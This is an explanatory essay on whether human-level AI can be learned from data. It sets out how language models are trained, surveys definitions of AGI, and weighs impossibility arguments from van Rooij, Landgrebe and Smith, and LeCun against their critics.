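# Why human cognition may be hard to replicate, and how much of the world datasets leave out

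## The claims and the terms they use

Human-level AI, often called artificial general intelligence (AGI), is AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks. Researchers disagree sharply about how near it is. The dispute centres on language models, which are neural networks trained first to predict text and then to follow instructions and solve problems. Their progress has been fast and uneven. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, found from evidence up to December 2025 that leading systems matched or beat experts on standardised tests in many professional and scientific subjects but struggled with unfamiliar interfaces and unusual problems.

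Many researchers take AI's struggles as a sign of a fundamental limitation. Their argument usually contains three claims, which people often treat as one: that the world contains more than any dataset records, that human minds do things present training methods do not reproduce, and that human-level AI is therefore distant or impossible.

Gaps in datasets don't necessarily make human cognition hard to replicate, because people also manage without complete records. For example, a recipe that calls for frying onions over a medium heat until soft leaves out the burner that runs hot, the thin pan, the blunt knife and the salt on the wrong shelf. Even all the world's cookbooks together don't cover the hob in a stranger's flat, because nobody wrote about it. Yet a decent cook manages there. She opens drawers until she finds a pan, watches how fast the butter browns, and turns the heat down. She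 can do this without a record of that kitchen because she knows what kitchens have in common and how to find out the rest on the spot.

A machine could in principle do the same. Suppose one had practised in ten thousand kitchens, real or simulated, and had learned to look, measure and correct. Its training data would still leave out as much of the world as before, including the next kitchen, but the machine would be able to cook dinner there. Missing data therefore supports the conclusion that human-level AI is distant only if training cannot produce the ability to look and correct. That further claim, about minds and methods, needs its own evidence.

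Some researchers agree that the world is rich but aren't pessimistic about replicating human cognition. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue that the physical world is too rich and too random for a machine to gain much by predicting it pixel by pixel. They propose that it instead predict a compact summary of whatever drives events, and they hope for systems that adapt well enough to beat people at any task people can do. Their group includes Yann LeCun, a well-known critic of relying on language models alone.

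A real difference between minds and machines does not settle the matter either, because a machine that lacks something people have may reach the same result in another way. Chess programs, for example, beat Magnus Carlsen without thinking as he does. Someone who calls replication "impossible" has to identify a barrier that no future method could overcome, while calling it "distant" requires only a barrier to present methods and an estimate of how long researchers will need to find better ones.

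### How a language model learns

A neural network uses a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn an input into an output through layers of simple arithmetic. In pretraining, developers run a huge body of text through the network, which predicts each token (a word or part of one) from the tokens before it by assigning a probability to every possible token. If the text runs "bring the water to the" and the next word is "boil", the penalty is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the network assigned to "boil". The penalty is about 0.7 for a probability of one half and about 4.6 for one in a hundred. An algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the penalty, and the process repeats over billions or trillions of examples. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The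 network acquires grammar and physics to the extent that they improve its predictions, without anyone entering them by hand.

The result is a base model, which continues text well but does not reliably do what a user asks. Developers therefore train it further, partly by more imitation, on smaller sets of chosen examples, and partly by reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error. In reinforcement learning, the model produces an answer, a person or a program scores it, and the weights shift so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Scores can reflect which answers people prefer. In mathematics and programming, they can come from an automatic check that the answer is right or that the code runs. This matters for the dispute because a model can then improve on problems for which nobody has written out a solution. The same experts found that, during 2025, gains came increasingly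 from this later training and from extra computation when the model is used, and less from larger models alone.

Arguments about what such training can achieve use a few technical terms. The training distribution is the pattern of situations from which the examples came, including how often each kind occurs. For a machine that learned to cook in British homes, it might be mostly gas and electric hobs, with some induction hobs and no open fires. Generalisation means doing well on cases that were not among the examples. Cooking in another British kitchen requires an easier kind of generalisation, because that kitchen is a fresh draw from the same distribution. Cooking over an open fire on a beach involves a distribution shift, which is a difference between the situations in training and those in use. Mathematical guarantees about learning exist for fresh draws from an unchanged distribution,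 but they are much weaker or absent once the distribution changes.

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) recommend in *A Definition of AGI* that testers rephrase their questions, because a company may have trained its model on the test itself or on something very similar. Such a model may answer the original question correctly but get the rephrased version wrong.

How large a shift is depends partly on how it is described. A kitchen with unfamiliar cutlery and a familiar stove is new if the description includes cutlery, but not if it covers only sources of heat. The common claim that AI fails "outside its training data" is therefore hard to test unless the critic says beforehand which differences count. Taken literally, the claim is false, because language models answer questions every day that do not appear in their data.

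The remaining term is inductive bias, which is a learner's preference for some patterns over others before it sees the data. A learner needs this preference because examples alone never determine what to expect in a new case. Suppose one litre of water boiled after four minutes and two litres after eight. A straight line through those points predicts twelve minutes for three litres, but infinitely many curves pass through the same points and predict something else. The line and the curves fit the data equally well, so a learner that chooses the line does so because of its inductive bias.

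According to the "No Free Lunch" theorem, no single learning method works best on every problem. Goldfeder and colleagues conclude from it that better performance always rests on assumptions about the target distribution, and this applies to people too. Much of the claim that minds do what machines cannot is a claim about inductive bias. The claim is that children have or soon develop preferences that suit the actual world, while a neural network's preferences suit it less well, so the network needs more data to make up the difference. The theorem does not settle whether this is true, because it covers all possible problems, most of which have no pattern, and the world people live in is much more orderly.

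### Older forms of the worry

The same worry arose about rules long before anyone trained a language model. In 1960 John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, proposed a program that would hold its knowledge as sentences of logic and deduce from them what to do. Twenty years later, in *Circumscription*, he described what had gone wrong and called it the qualification problem. For example, the rule that a rowboat can carry someone across a river holds only if the boat has oars and rowlocks that are unbroken and fit each other. One can add conditions until the rule is almost impossible to apply, and people will still think of more.

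He illustrated this with a puzzle in which missionaries and cannibals must cross a river in a small boat. An annoying solver proposes walking upstream to a bridge, since nobody has ruled one out. When told there is no bridge, the solver proposes a helicopter. When shown the intended answer, he objects that the boat might leak or a sea monster might swallow it. No finite list of exclusions can rule out every such objection, yet ordinary people see at once what the puzzle is about.

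McCarthy's remedy was to let a program jump to conclusions in a disciplined way, by assuming that the only obstacles are those whose existence follows from the facts it has. Ordinary logic does not permit this. If a conclusion follows from a set of facts *A*, it also follows from every larger set that contains *A*, so a new fact can never overturn it. Under McCarthy's rule, learning that the boat leaks does overturn the conclusion that it can be used. McCarthy acknowledged that the conclusion is correct only if the reasoner has taken all the relevant facts into account.

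The Hungarian-British philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that people can know more than they can tell. Almost anyone can pick out a friend's face in a crowd without being able to describe it well enough for a stranger to do the same. Cyclists, drivers and cooks also know how to do things they can't fully explain. Such tacit knowledge was a serious obstacle to automation as long as programmers had to write down each step. In 2014 the economist David Autor used it to explain why computers had taken over routine clerical work but left much cleaning, caring and persuading to people.

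One can read Polanyi as saying that the rules are stored in the mind but are hard to state. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at Berkeley, denied that skill rests on stored rules, first at length in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). In the account he later developed with his brother Stuart, beginners do follow rules. For example, a learner driver changes gear at the speed the instructor named. With practice, the driver stops using the rule, even unconsciously, and responds directly to how the situation looks and sounds. An engineer who interviews experts for their rules will therefore collect the ones they learned as beginners and no longer use.

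### From writing rules to finding examples

Learning from data removed the obstacle in the form McCarthy, Polanyi and Autor described. Nobody has to say what makes a face familiar if a network can learn from millions of photographs labelled with names. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo won four out of five games against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players of Go, a board game in which even masters cannot fully explain their moves. A language model seems to have acquired something like McCarthy's default about the rowboat without a list of qualifications, by processing a great deal of text by people who take oars for granted and mention them mainly when they are missing. But the default is only as good as the text, so it may fail when the trouble is of a kind nobody wrote about.

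People no longer have to write down the rules for a task, but examples of it have to exist. Photographs of faces are abundant because people take them for other reasons, but hardly anyone records how dough feels to a baker who decides that it needs another minute. Reinforcement learning reduces the need for existing examples, since a system can produce its own by trying things, but it needs somewhere to practise and some way to tell success from failure. A mathematics problem with a known answer easily provides both, while for a dinner for six, someone has to build the kitchen and judge the food.

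Dreyfus's case against rule-following does not apply to neural networks, as he recognised, because they store no explicit rules. In a 1988 essay, he and his brother Stuart raised another doubt, that a network might generalise from its examples in ways no person would unless it shared much of the brain's structure and perhaps the body and needs that go with it. This worry about inductive bias has held up better than the attack on rules, but it shows only that a network may generalise strangely. Enough varied data might correct this, but the brothers had no way to test that in 1988.

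### What counts as human-level

Any claim about how close AGI is also depends on how AGI is defined, and the definitions differ widely. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defined it in its 2018 Charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This wording doesn't exclude plumbing, nursing or cooking, which are all economically valuable. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) reported that the company's newer principles put less weight on AGI.

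Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave physical work out of their definition of AGI, which is an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They take ten broad abilities from the psychology of human intelligence testing, among them reasoning, working memory and visual processing, and give each a weight of 10%. They exclude motor skill and touch because they want to measure the mind rather than the quality of its limbs and sensors. On this scale, GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57% in October 2025, and both scored zero for storing new long-term memories. Newer models have since replaced both, but the warning about totals still applies, that a system could score 90% and still be badly impaired if the missing 10% were long-term memory. They use a separate term, "Replacement AI", for systems that do almost all tasks better and more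 cheaply than people, including physical tasks.

These definitions differ on whether AGI must be able to work in a stranger's kitchen. A system could score 100% on the scale of Hendrycks and colleagues without being able to crack an egg. *Physical AI* (2026), a long survey of robotics research, sets the goal of "physical AGI", meaning a system that acts effectively across tasks, environments and kinds of robot body, and learns new skills when it doesn't know enough, without being redesigned for each task. One person could call AGI close by the cognitive definition and another could call it remote by the physical one, even if they agree about what every existing machine can do.

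A definition of AGI can leave out physical work and still set a standard that a well-educated adult would fail in nearly every occupation. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts about AI, also limits its definition to non-physical work in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). It requires AGI to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every primarily non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

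In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose testing systems on ten cognitive faculties rather than against a single threshold. For each faculty, they would report what share of adults the system outperforms, using a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. They count motor movements, along with speech and text, among the outputs a mind can generate. They expect a system below the human median on even one faculty to struggle in at least some real situations.

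All these definitions take people as the standard of generality, which Goldfeder and colleagues reject. They argue that human intelligence is itself specialised, because evolution fitted people to a narrow range of tasks that mattered for survival, and that people feel general because they cannot perceive their blind spots. Carlsen plays chess superbly by human standards but poorly compared with an ordinary chess program. The things that come most easily to people, such as walking, are also among the hardest for machines (Moravec's paradox). *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues similarly, on theoretical grounds, that human competence depends on the distribution of tasks to which people have adapted. It adds that people differ so much in upbringing, schooling and tools that "human-level" has no fixed reference point.

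Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They grant that no finite system does well at everything, but say a brain can learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody has enough of these, and that under real limits people can handle only a small fraction of the possible problems. Both sides can be right, since Hassabis is describing an idealised brain and his critics an actual one. The dispute also does little to settle when machines will match people. If human skill is that narrow, machines have less to match, which should make the task easier. But human skill includes moving about and handling objects, for which evolution had a very long time to prepare people and for which recorded examples are scarce.

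The specialised view does change what to measure. Goldfeder and colleagues would measure how quickly a system learns a new task instead of checking it against a list of skills. They mention a test proposed by Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, in which a machine enters a random kitchen and has to make a cup of coffee. By their measure, a machine that ruins two pots before it masters an unfamiliar coffee maker ranks above one that ruins ten, regardless of what was in either machine's training data.

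## The case that human-level AI cannot be learned from data

Two groups of researchers claim to have found a mathematical barrier to human-level AI that no future method could overcome. One argues that finding a human-like program by learning from examples would take an astronomical amount of time, even with perfect data. The other argues that perfect data cannot exist, because people and their surroundings keep changing in ways that no past sample captures.

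### An engineer with perfect data

In their argument about time, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, accept that human thinking is a form of computation, so some program could in principle behave as people do. To examine whether anyone could find that program by machine learning, they imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under better conditions than any real engineer. Ingenia can draw examples of human behaviour free of error and bias, and can use any learning method, including ones not yet invented. They reason that if the task is infeasible even for Ingenia, it must be infeasible for real engineers, who train their systems largely on text scraped from the internet.

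Each example pairs a situation with something a person might do in it. "The butter is starting to smoke" might go with "take the pan off the heat". Van Rooij and colleagues write both as strings of zeros and ones, and *n* is the length of the situation string. *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, and *B*ₛ is the smaller set of things a person might do in situation *s*. A program that picked behaviours at random would do something human-like with probability |*B*ₛ|/|*B*|. If ten of a thousand possible behaviours are human-like, that probability is 1%.

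They call Ingenia's task AI-by-Learning. Ingenia has a way of drawing examples from a distribution *D* and a limit *K* on the length of the program, which stands for the available computer memory. The task is to find a program *A*, no longer than *K*, for which

Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ|/|*B*| + ε(*n*).

The program must do something human-like more often than random picking would, by a margin ε(*n*). The margin can be small, but it has to be "non-negligible", meaning it shrinks no faster than 1/*n*ᵈ for some fixed number *d*. Ingenia's method may also fail most of the time, as long as its probability of producing such a program is non-negligible in the same sense. These requirements are so weak that, in the example with a thousand behaviours, a program that was right slightly more than 1% of the time could pass.

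Van Rooij and colleagues claim to prove that the task is nevertheless intractable. Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size, such as *n*³. For *n* = 100, that is a million steps, which a laptop finishes almost at once. If the number of steps grows like 2ⁿ instead, the same input takes about 10³⁰ steps, and a machine doing a billion steps a second would need some 40 trillion years. Van Rooij and colleagues claim specifically that the task is NP-hard, which means it is at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody has found a fast method. Most computer scientists believe that none exists, although nobody has proved it.

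The proof works by reduction, which means showing that a fast solution to one problem would also give a fast solution to another that is known to be hard. The hard problem here is called Perfect-vs-Chance. It provides examples that each pair a string of *n* bits with a single bit, and guarantees that one of two things is true. Either some efficient program of length at most *k* predicts the single bit correctly every time, or no program of that length beats a coin toss by more than a margin that shrinks almost exponentially as *n* grows. The task is to say which is the case. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this is intractable, even though the two cases are so far apart.

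Now suppose that Ingenia did have a fast method for AI-by-Learning. One could give it the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, with the strings as situations and the single bits as behaviours, and test the program it returns on fresh examples. If a perfect program exists, each run has a non-negligible probability of returning a program that beats a coin toss. Even if only one run in 10,000 succeeds on average, 50,000 runs will include a success more than 99% of the time. If no program of that length beats a coin toss, no run can return one. Running the method many times and keeping the best program would therefore distinguish the two cases in a reasonable time. Hirahara's result rules that out, so the fast method cannot exist. Van Rooij and colleagues call this the Ingenia Theorem.

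They conclude from the theorem that any AI engineers build in the next few decades will be a "decoy", which looks human-like only because nobody has tested it hard enough. They see the same difficulty in separate abilities such as language or reasoning, which they regard as open-ended too. Modelling the mind in pieces would not help, they argue, because if the pieces were easy to learn and easy to fit together, the whole would be easy to learn too. Their main target is the claim that AGI is inevitable. They argue that anyone who says a search is bound to succeed must have a feasible way of conducting it.

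Even if the proof is sound, these conclusions go beyond what it establishes. Van Rooij and colleagues say that existing systems fail to meet even the theorem's low standard, which is hard to believe of a language model asked how to cook rice. Nearly every string of a hundred characters is gibberish, so a random string has practically no chance of being a human-like reply, and a model that gave one even occasionally would do far better than chance. Van Rooij and colleagues cite studies in which systems that had seemed human-like proved less so under stricter tests, but a system can differ systematically from people and still do far better than random guessing.

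Their best defence is that the theorem describes what happens as situations become more complex, and they allow that the problem may be solvable for trivially simple ones. But a result of this kind does not establish how complex a situation must be before the problem becomes too hard to solve. They also warn that an AI will be wrong in "exponentially many situations", but these could be a small fraction of all situations. Among 2¹⁰⁰ equally likely situations, a program that erred in 2⁹⁰ of them would be wrong less than once in a thousand times.

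The task also concerns human-likeness, which is narrower than competence. A chess program that wins with a move no person would consider has failed at it. This difference matters less to van Rooij and colleagues than to forecasters, because van Rooij and colleagues are mainly concerned with scientists who treat AI systems as explanations of the mind. A news page from Radboud University, where van Rooij and Guest work, compares such systems with tide tables, which people made long before they knew what caused the tides. The comparison is a good one, but sailors could still use those tables, and an AI system can likewise be useful without explaining the mind.

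### Arbitrary examples and human ones

Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, objects to the proof itself. *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) first applies the argument to ImageNet, a large collection of photographs with labels saying what they show. Every step still holds when "human behaviour" is replaced with "the labels of ImageNet photographs". The same argument would therefore show that no machine can feasibly learn to classify those photographs, but neural networks learned to do so in 2012.

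Because one could reply that ImageNet is intractable in theory and that engineers succeeded by luck, Guerzhoy offers a simpler case, in which a machine has to learn whether the average brightness of an image is above or below the middle of the scale. A machine can plainly learn this, yet the same argument would "prove" that it can't. Something must be wrong with the proof or with the way it represents the task.

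He traces the fault to *D*, which stands for two different distributions. When van Rooij and colleagues introduce Ingenia, *D* is the distribution of situations and human responses to them. In the reduction, *D* is any distribution the Perfect-vs-Chance problem supplies, as long as a computer can draw examples from it quickly. Even if Ingenia had a method that worked well on human behaviour, the method might not work on the artificial examples that make Perfect-vs-Chance hard. In that case, one could not use it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance, and no contradiction would follow.

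The proof is valid if AI-by-Learning means learning from any distribution, which Guerzhoy notes is how the paper's appendix defines the task. But then the theorem shows only that no feasible method can learn every pattern a simple program could produce. Computer scientists have known this, at least in outline, since Leslie Valiant's 1984 work on learning. It doesn't establish whether a feasible method can learn the patterns in human behavior, which are far from arbitrary. Human chess moves follow the rules of chess, for example, and photographs contain objects made of parts, with edges and surfaces. A learner can exploit this kind of order, which most of the distributions covered by the theorem lack.

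Guerzhoy compares the mistake to one about logic puzzles. The problem known as SAT is to decide whether a list of conditions on yes-or-no choices can all hold at once. For example, a host might be choosing guests under conditions such as "invite at least one of Anna, Ben and Carla" and "leave out at least one of Ben, Carla and David". SAT is a standard example of a problem that is hard in general, but it becomes easy if no condition mentions more than two people. Once the host leaves Anna out, "Anna or Ben" forces Ben in, and "not both Ben and Carla" then forces Carla out, so following the chain quickly reveals any contradiction. This version is called 2-SAT, and every 2-SAT puzzle is also a SAT puzzle. The hardness of SAT therefore does not show that a given host has a hard problem, because that depends on the host's particular conditions.

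Van Rooij and colleagues have shown that the general class of learning problems is hard, but not that learning human behaviour is one of the hard cases. This also undermines their claim that Ingenia's task is easier than a real engineer's. Ingenia does have perfect data and a low standard to meet, but Ingenia's method must also work for every distribution, which no real engineer's method has to do.

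The closest thing to an answer from the proof's defenders is that *D* is not completely arbitrary, since a computer must be able to sample from it quickly. Guerzhoy finds this point in the paper and in van Rooij's online comments, but replies that it excludes too little. A cryptographic hash function, for instance, scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can feasibly work backwards from the result. A computer can quickly produce examples of such scrambling that may be impossible to learn from, but nobody has shown that ordinary human behaviour contains anything like them. It is unclear whether van Rooij and colleagues have since answered him in print.

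Another way to repair the argument starts from the fact that people can follow instructions. A person with pencil and paper can carry out a scrambling procedure step by step, so perhaps some human behaviour is unlearnable. Guerzhoy replies that a learner may have a much easier job if the data include the person's working or the text of the procedure. If the data leave out both, the problem becomes hard because the learner lacks information it needs. Nobody can learn to predict messages encrypted with a random key that is kept secret and used only once, but that isn't a failure of intelligence.

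A successful proof would also have to deal with inductive bias. The networks that first succeeded on ImageNet had a layered design that suited photographs, and an unguided search through all possible programs would have got nowhere. Children come to behave like the people around them within a few years and from a limited number of examples, so at least one kind of learner has a bias that suits human behaviour, though perhaps no one will ever find one that works as well. Van Rooij and colleagues could fairly reply that a child starts with a human brain and Ingenia does not. The task would then be to find the right starting point, and their theorem does not establish how hard that is.

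Guerzhoy does not claim to have shown that human behaviour can be learned, and he agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved AGI to be inevitable. Whether the task is feasible remains as open as it was before the theorem. But his objection seems to me decisive against the theorem as a claim about human minds, since one can make the ImageNet substitution without holding any view about AI.

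### A world that does not repeat itself

Van Rooij and colleagues gave Ingenia a fixed distribution to draw from. Jobst Landgrebe, who runs an AI software company, and the philosopher Barry Smith deny that human behaviour has a fixed distribution. They made the case in their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), then restated it and answered their critics in *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026). They argue that a computer can only run a mathematical model, whether a person wrote the model or a training algorithm produced it. In their view, the human brain and its surroundings are complex systems that never settle into balance and whose parts interact in changing ways. Mathematics can model such systems only partially and for limited purposes, so they conclude that no computer will reproduce what these systems do. They do not appeal to a soul or anything else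 outside physics, and they describe their position as a strict form of materialism.

The formal core of the argument is a property called ergodicity. A process is ergodic if following one case for a long time gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. Someone who rolls one fair die a million times will get an average very close to 3.5, and so will a million people who each roll a die once. In symbols, where *X*(*t*) is the quantity at time *t* and E[*X*] is its average across all cases,

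lim (1/*T*) ∫₀ᵀ *X*(*t*) d*t* = E[*X*] as *T* → ∞.

As an example of a non-ergodic process, suppose half the coins in a bag have two heads and the other half have two tails. Each person draws one coin and keeps tossing it. About half of the group's tosses come up heads, but each person gets either all heads or all tails. Mathematically, a process is non-ergodic if it splits into separate regions that no case ever leaves, and more than one of those regions has a positive probability.

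Landgrebe and Smith take a subtler example from the physicist Ole Peters. A gambler repeatedly stakes everything on a coin toss. Heads multiplies the gambler's wealth by 1.5, and tails by 0.6. The average factor per round is ½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05, an average gain of 5%. But a gambler who starts with £100 and gets one head and one tail ends up with £100 × 1.5 × 0.6 = £90. Over many rounds heads and tails come up about equally often, so the typical factor per round is √(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.949, a loss of about 5%.

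Both figures are correct. After two rounds, the four equally likely results are £225, £90, £90 and £36. Their average is £110.25, which is exactly two rounds of 5% growth, but three of the four results are losses. After a hundred rounds, the average is over £13,000, while a gambler with fifty heads and fifty tails has about 52 pence. The average is so high because a few very lucky gamblers win huge sums, while almost everyone else is ruined.

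From here Landgrebe and Smith turn to machine learning. Training adjusts a system to reduce its average penalty on the examples,

(1/*N*) Σ ℓ(*f*(*x*ᵢ), *y*ᵢ),

where *f*(*x*ᵢ) is the system's answer to example *i*, *y*ᵢ is the right answer and ℓ is the penalty for the difference. The guarantee that this figure will be close to the average penalty in use holds only for an unchanged distribution. Landgrebe and Smith argue that people and their environment are non-ergodic, so the distribution in use will always differ from the one in training. No sample of past behaviour can then represent future behaviour adequately, and excellent results in training guarantee nothing.

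This step has a gap, because a process can be non-ergodic without its distribution ever changing. The bag of coins is the same every day, and anyone who watches many people toss their coins will learn what is in it. The gamble is just as easy to learn, since a simple program could record the results, work out the odds and advise everyone to stop playing. Landgrebe and Smith themselves warn that the gamble does not generalise to real complex systems, and that it should not lead anyone to think non-ergodic processes can be modelled as regular ones. But non-ergodicity alone doesn't stop a machine from learning, so they also need to claim that the world changes over time and that the changes follow no pattern a machine could pick up.

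Their argument is more persuasive where there is only one case to observe. Someone who had seen only one coin from the bag, and only heads, would be badly wrong about the rest. Humanity has one recorded history, and no amount of data from it will show how the financial crisis of 2008 might otherwise have gone. But most of what people do has been done many times. Millions of people have burnt onions, and a machine that has learned from many of them has data from more than one trajectory.

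The missing guarantee is also weaker evidence than it may seem, because theory does not predict that a system will fail when the distribution changes. A recipe learned on last year's onions still works on this year's. How much a change matters depends on whether it affects what the system relies on, and we cannot tell that just from knowing that two distributions differ.

### Can a large enough network, or a simulated brain, get round this?

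Defenders of AGI have sometimes answered with the universal approximation theorem, which concerns what neural networks can represent. In 1989 George Cybenko, and separately Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White, published proofs that a network with a single layer between input and output can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs as closely as desired, if the layer is wide enough. If intelligent behaviour is a function that maps what a person perceives to what they do, a large enough network could represent it.

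Landgrebe and Smith accept the theorem but deny that it helps. It proves that suitable weights exist, but not that training on finite examples will find them. It also applies to a fixed function on a bounded range, whereas people live in surroundings whose boundaries keep shifting. Finally, it assumes that there is a stable function to approximate.

They are right that the theorem does not cover learning. Their doubt that human behaviour is a stable function of its input is less convincing. A cook may respond differently to the same smell of burning on different days, but that may be because on one of those days she has already burnt the toast twice. If the input includes what happened earlier, the function may be stable. But there are then vastly more possible inputs, and hardly any of them will appear in the data, so the original problem of learning from few examples remains.

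A deeper reply comes from physics. The Church-Turing thesis, from the 1930s, holds that a simple idealised computer can calculate anything a person could calculate by following a mechanical procedure. In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch proposed a stronger, physical version, now called the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, which holds that a universal computing machine can perfectly simulate every finite physical system. Ordinary computers cannot do this for quantum systems in his strict sense, so he described a quantum computer that could. A brain is a physical system, so if the principle is true, a computer could in theory simulate one, and the simulation would do whatever the brain does.

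Landgrebe and Smith object that the principle is an unproved conjecture. They add that simulating a brain would require knowing the equation that governs it, the initial state of its roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, and the surroundings with which it constantly exchanges energy and information. No one has such a model or could take the measurements. Even a perfect simulation of one brain, they say, would reproduce only one course of events and would not predict an open environment.

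The point about measurement is a good reason not to expect anyone to build AGI by copying a brain particle by particle. It doesn't show that AGI is impossible, because nobody has shown that a machine must copy a brain at that level of detail, or at all. The last objection assumes that AI must predict an open environment, which human brains can't do reliably either. To reach human level, a simulated cook would only have to burn the onions and rescue dinner as often as the real one.

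### Do people do any better?

In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2024), William Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher at the University at Buffalo, objects that Landgrebe and Smith demand of self-driving cars "the sort of reliability that can be provided by mathematical proof", which human drivers don't offer. A self-driving car might have accidents that no person would have and still be safer than a human driver, if it had fewer serious accidents in total. Human intelligence also covers a range, and a machine only has to fall within it.

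Rapaport also distinguishes two meanings of "cannot". It can mean that mathematicians have no method at present for modelling complex systems fully, or that no such method could exist. Alan Turing proved an impossibility of the second kind when he showed that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to decide, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Landgrebe and Smith also claim an impossibility of the second kind, but Rapaport finds no such proof in their book. They grant that mathematicians will discover new types of model, then cite the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg as having ruled out the revolution that would be needed. Rapaport observes that physicists before Newton and Leibniz might have been just as sure that nobody would invent the calculus.

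Landgrebe and Smith deny that their argument sets the bar at perfection. They say nobody knows how to model, at any level of exactness, even a parrot that masters a situation it has never met. This answers the charge, but it again relies on what people do not yet know. They also accept that language models are workable partial models of a complex system, since they get syntax mostly right. If partial models can be useful, the question is how good they can get, and Landgrebe and Smith's mathematics sets no upper limit on that.

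Engineers often manage with approximations. In *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*, Jonathan Simon (2023), a philosopher at the Université de Montréal, points out that even the motion of three bodies under gravity is too hard to solve exactly in most cases, yet NASA has steered a spacecraft into an asteroid. He also distinguishes copying an individual from producing another of the same kind. No one can build a model that predicts to the minute when a particular hurricane will reach land, but meteorologists can build models that behave as hurricanes generally do. Similarly, someone who hopes to live on as a computer program may need a copy of their own brain, but an engineer who wants AGI needs only a system with human-level intelligence.

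Simon also doubts that machines lack the properties that Landgrebe and Smith reserve for complex systems. A neural network's weights keep changing during training and can get stuck in one region of possible settings, so their final values depend on their starting values. This non-ergodic behaviour doesn't make the network intelligent, but it makes it harder to argue that computers are too orderly to be intelligent.

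The most serious difficulty for Landgrebe and Smith is that people also learn from a limited past and meet a future that differs from it. If a finite sample of a changing world could never prepare a learner for what comes next, it could not prepare a child either. Simon presents this as a dilemma about coping with events such as hurricanes and stock market crashes. People cope with them only through rough and often mistaken approximations, and computer models are among their best tools for doing so. If that counts as coping, a machine may be able to cope too. If it doesn't, people can't cope either, and the argument hasn't identified anything they can do that machines can't.

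Landgrebe and Smith answer that the human brain can respond adequately to such processes "without any preparation", and they define intelligence as this ability. People do handle things they have never met, but hardly without preparation. A cook manages in a stranger's kitchen because it shares something with the kitchens she knows. If it shared nothing with them, she could succeed only by luck.

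So the world must be regular enough for a finite past to be useful, at least to a learner like her. Brains may still exploit that regularity in a way no machine will manage, and evolution may have given them a long head start. Showing this would require comparing how people and machines learn, since the world is equally non-ergodic for both. Landgrebe and Smith predict that tests built from constantly renewed material will show machines unable to cope with sequences of tokens that were absent from their training. Language models already handle new sentences, so the prediction is worth testing only for situations that differ more deeply from the training data.

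## The case that text leaves out most of what people learn from

A child spends years watching, listening and handling things before she can read, while a language model begins with text. Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist until he left in late 2025 to found AMI Labs, argues that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI. He judges whether AI is human-level by how quickly it learns new tasks, as in his paper with Goldfeder.

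### A child's eyes and all the text online

LeCun calculates that a four-year-old has taken in about as much data through her eyes as a typical language model gets from its training text. In the version that the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026), the text publicly available on the internet comes to about 20 to 30 trillion tokens, and a typical model trains on most of it. At about 3 bytes per token, that is 60 to 90 terabytes. By the age of four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 57.6 million seconds, and her optic nerves carry about 2 megabytes to the brain each second, which comes to about 115 terabytes. LeCun rounds both totals to 100 terabytes.

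The 2-megabyte figure is a rough estimate. In a September 2026 keynote, which the technology site 雷峰网 published as *Yann LeCun 万字演讲*, LeCun assumed that each eye has a million nerve fibres, each carrying about one byte a second. He added that a person would need about 400,000 years to read all that text.

The argument is strongest as a claim about what the data contain. People write for readers who have already seen milk boil over, so they rarely describe how the surface swells just before it does. A four-year-old has watched it happen. She has heard far fewer words than a language model is trained on, at most about 60 million by the age of five (Frank, 2023), so much of what she knows about milk and pans must come from somewhere else. LeCun thinks it comes largely from watching, since a baby under three months can hardly grasp anything and yet is already learning. He accepts that language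 models are useful and, according to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026), grants that they handle sequences of symbols well and pass exams.

The calculation supports a much weaker claim than this. One small child's eyes deliver about as many raw bytes as all the public text online, so text is less abundant than it seems, but that does not show that text contains too little to learn from. The number of bytes doesn't determine how much a learner can get from them, since a hundred terabytes of footage of a blank wall would teach neither a model nor a child anything. The model and the child also learn different things from similar amounts of data, with the model able to explain tax law and the child able to pour milk.

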